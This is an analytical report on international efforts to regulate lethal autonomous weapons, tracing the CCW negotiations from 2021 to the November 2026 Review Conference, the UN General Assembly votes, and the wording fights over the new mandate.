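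Russia's objections that week went well beyond autonomous weapons. It opposed three days of talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines, and it had a reference to the humanitarian harm of cluster munitions removed after agreeing to it earlier. When Panama proposed a paragraph on women's participation, Russia offered a weaker version, which Panama accepted. A few hours later Russia asked the committee to delete the whole paragraph, and Ireland checked with the chair that Russia was objecting to its own text.

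A broader resistance to humanitarian arms control explains more of this than an interest in autonomous weapons does. Russia had been open about its resistance. In September 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will, it expressed alarm at "increasing attempts" to treat humanitarian concerns as an absolute reason for restricting weapons.

The opposing governments pointed to disagreements about law and technology, and it would be hard to dismiss all of them as acting in bad faith. In the GGE, France, Japan, Russia and the United States had argued that autonomy could improve compliance with international humanitarian law, and that this law does not explicitly require human involvement. The United States added that autonomous weapons could sometimes raise ethical standards, partly by protecting soldiers. Bruun counts ten states, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, that warned to varying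 degrees against regulating too early.

Critics of the outcome provide the best evidence that this disagreement was real. The 16 states for which Switzerland spoke acknowledged that consensus on which weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet". Only six of them appear on Human Rights Watch's list of 40 countries in favour of new law. Switzerland did not support a legally binding instrument at the time, according to Bruun. Disappointment with the mandate was therefore more widespread than support for a treaty, and campaigners who treated the disappointed states and the treaty's supporters as a single majority overstated their position.

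Still, disagreement about a treaty's content is a weak reason to refuse negotiations, because negotiations are meant to settle such disagreements. The accuracy argument counts only against banning every autonomous weapon, which the two-tier approach would not have done. If states needed to discuss the subject further, they needed more meeting days, which the United States accepted and Russia did not. Sincere doubts can explain much of the American position but less of Russia's.

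### The empty report and the majority's choice

Boulanin points to an earlier cause, the GGE's failure to agree on a substantive report. This left the conference with "little of substance to build on" apart from a proposal for a new mandate. The conference also had only five days, and had to review the rest of the convention in that time. With an agreed set of recommendations, delegations could have argued over the next step instead of whether the group should continue.

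This explains why ambitions fell so quickly, but the report was empty because of the same opposition a week earlier. The missing material was also available in Geneva in Pecsteen's summary, part of which Sri Lanka endorsed on the opening day. At the conference, Russia objected even to mentioning that summary. A fuller report would have helped supporters make their case, but Russia could still have refused the mandate.

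That left the other delegations to choose between a weak mandate and none, much as Moyes had expected. In Main Committee II, Sri Lanka (2021) repeated that it wanted a negotiating mandate and said that merely continuing the discussions would be inadequate, but agreed to support the draft "in the spirit of consensus". According to Acheson, nearly all the delegations that spoke on Thursday expressed deep regret and would join a consensus only for the sake of compromise.

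Any treaty supporter could have blocked the text, just as Russia could. But that would have left the GGE with no mandate at all for 2022, and supporters would have had to continue through a later CCW meeting or in another forum. Accepting the draft kept the major military powers in the discussion and gave supporters ten days to present their proposals. However, supporters gave up the chance to force an immediate decision about leaving the CCW, and Russia obtained a mandate it could accept without changing its position.

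## The General Assembly votes and the second attempt in Geneva, 2022 to 2026

After the December 2021 conference, Stop Killer Robots expected governments to take the issue of autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they had done with landmines and cluster munitions. Governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which voted on it every year from 2023. But no resolution opened treaty talks, and supporters of a treaty returned to Geneva in November 2026 for the Seventh Review Conference, which again gave no mandate to negotiate.

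The GGE's 2022 meetings produced little, and its report listed options without choosing among them. When the parties renewed the mandate that November, they told the group to speed up its consideration of proposals, according to wording quoted by the United Nations (2023). The group's task was still to elaborate "possible measures" by consensus.

### Votes without a veto

The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few objectors cannot stop a resolution there. It can also convene treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons. But its resolutions on disarmament are not binding, and states can stay out of any treaty that follows, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the nuclear ban.

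In October 2023, shortly before the first vote, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called on governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The date had no legal force, but it gave supporters a target in the same year as the next Review Conference.

The First Committee votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does, and the totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes.

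| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

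Russia and Belarus voted against every resolution. India, Mali and Niger joined them in the committee in 2023, but in 2024 the only other opponent was North Korea, which had abstained the year before. In 2025 the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against, as did Israel, which had previously abstained. The same five states voted against in the committee in 2026, while China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

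The resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. In 2024 it arranged two days of informal consultations in New York, held in May 2025. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the text that the GGE was drafting "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026 the committee called on the parties to negotiate an instrument.

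These majorities are a poor measure of support for a treaty. The United States could vote for a report and for consultations without accepting binding rules. Even the 2026 text left the negotiating to the CCW, where Russia and the United States could use the consensus rule to block agreement. In the middle of the Review Conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was far fewer than the 163 that had backed the resolution, but well above the 68 the campaign had counted in 2021.

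### Elements of an instrument

In Geneva, the parties had given the GGE a more specific task in November 2023. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the content that an agreement might include, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. The group had ten days of formal meetings for this in each year from 2024 to 2026.

Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text at the August 2024 session. He combined governments' proposals into one draft and revised it as they commented, so that delegations argued over specific wording instead of repeating general positions. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that states had no obligation to adopt the final version. Agreement on any paragraph was also provisional. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing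 has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government that had accepted a passage for two years could still reject it in the last week.

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to negotiate from, in a statement quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the end of the GGE's last session a year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that held this view, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

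### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The GGE adopted its report by consensus at a session whose last day, 4 September 2026, ran into the early hours of the 5th. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. It would not cover a missile fired at a chosen ship, but it would probably cover the Harpy drone, because the drone's crew does not choose which radar it hits.

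The agreed elements also include several measures for complying with international humanitarian law:

- Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should suitably limit the types of target, the duration of an operation, its area and its scale.
- They should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible.
- States should guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.
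- Responsibility for using the weapons stays with people.

This was much more than the few paragraphs the GGE had agreed on in 2021. But Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law. That leaves out human rights law, which governs much of what police forces do.

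The cut to predictability affected one of the two bans the ICRC wanted, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the Review Conference, the ICRC wrote that this ban had wide support but did not get into the final text. The other ban, on weapons that target people, was also missing. The ICRC thought the GGE had mostly restated general principles of existing law. The agreement on weapons that cannot comply with that law fits this description.

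In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result" when he presented them the following week to the committee preparing the conference. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also shows that Austria was less enthusiastic. Its delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiations. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the group had failed to settle in its final week.

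Russia welcomed the report too, but wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also called work in other forums counterproductive. The GGE did not settle this dispute. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

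### Rival proposals and a conference without an agenda

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted the GGE to negotiate a protocol over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The article's author, Magnus Løvold, works for Lex International, which advocates for international law. The seven countries did not specify any prohibitions. They argued that delegations should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion.

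In a paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument, close to the code of conduct it had promoted in 2021. Governments could apply the instrument without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians.

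| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A slower treaty proposal in the conference papers | A draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted on 21 November | An instrument, with its legal force left open | Annual meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

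Before delegates could compare these plans, they had to deal with a Russian objection about who could speak. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, and to have it stopped entirely if any party complained that a speaker was being political. The main target was the European Union, which had used its observer time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended the week before without adopting their agendas because of this demand. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and Britain also objected.

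The dispute then disrupted the opening of the Review Conference on 16 November, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure that week, and they did not carry out the usual formal review of the convention and its protocols. They did endorse the GGE's elements and bargain over a new mandate, much of it behind closed doors.

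Russia's objection was not directly related to autonomous weapons, and Russia had made a similar one in 2024. But it used up time in a conference of only five days. On the Friday, *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that the talks were running out of time after Russia in particular had slowed them.

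### The night of 20 November

Early in the week, a clear majority supported the slower treaty proposal, with its 2028 deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to it. Løvold wanted a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the main steps in his account match the other reports.

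By Thursday evening the drafters had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the proposal's operative parts. The text now listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, since the CCW is already a framework treaty.

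During the night the treaty's supporters made concessions on its legal form. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the GGE was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

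The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to another AFP story, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Losing the word "protocol" was probably worse for supporters than losing "negotiate". The two o'clock draft still included "negotiate", but without "protocol", governments could have fulfilled it by negotiating a voluntary code.

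Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is only partly true. The United States had wanted an explicitly non-binding text and a longer timetable, but got neither. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, but the GGE now has to write an instrument. Both countries kept the power to stop that instrument from becoming binding, which mattered most to the treaty's supporters.

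### Three mandates compared

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "further consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| Object | "possible measures" | "a set of elements of an instrument", and other possible measures | "an instrument" |
| Legal force | Not stated | Not prejudged | Not prejudged, but the GGE must make a recommendation |
| Method | By consensus | By consensus | By consensus |
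| Formal meetings | 10 days in 2022 | 30 days over three years | 20 days over two years |

The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 mandate, so the progress is in what the GGE has to produce. "Possible measures" could have meant almost anything, and "elements" were only parts of a document. The GGE now has to produce a complete document based on the elements it has already agreed. In practice, drafting it by consensus will be hard to distinguish from negotiating it, though Russia can say that it never agreed to negotiate.

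The new mandate also requires the GGE, for the first time, to address whether an instrument should be legally binding. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But the group adopts its report by consensus, so one state can keep that recommendation out. Even if the group recommends a protocol, the parties would still have to agree to it.

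### An achievement or a collapse

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that efforts to set firm rules had stalled. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said the military powers had put up many obstacles, but a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

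Campaigners were much more negative. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations.

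Tegmark's description is too harsh, because the GGE now has to deliver a text by a set date, which it did not have to do after 2021. Thöni's is too generous. He told AFP that the process should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, but the mandate does not require this, because the delegations deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions about an hour before the end. Guterres and the ICRC wanted treaty negotiations finished by 2026, and the conference failed by that measure, since governments had not formally begun them by then.

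Some supporters had stopped relying on the CCW before the result was known. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. A week later Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look elsewhere. Neither speaks for a government, and the seven countries behind the most ambitious proposal had asked for negotiations inside the CCW. The GGE's next session is due to open on 1 March 2027.
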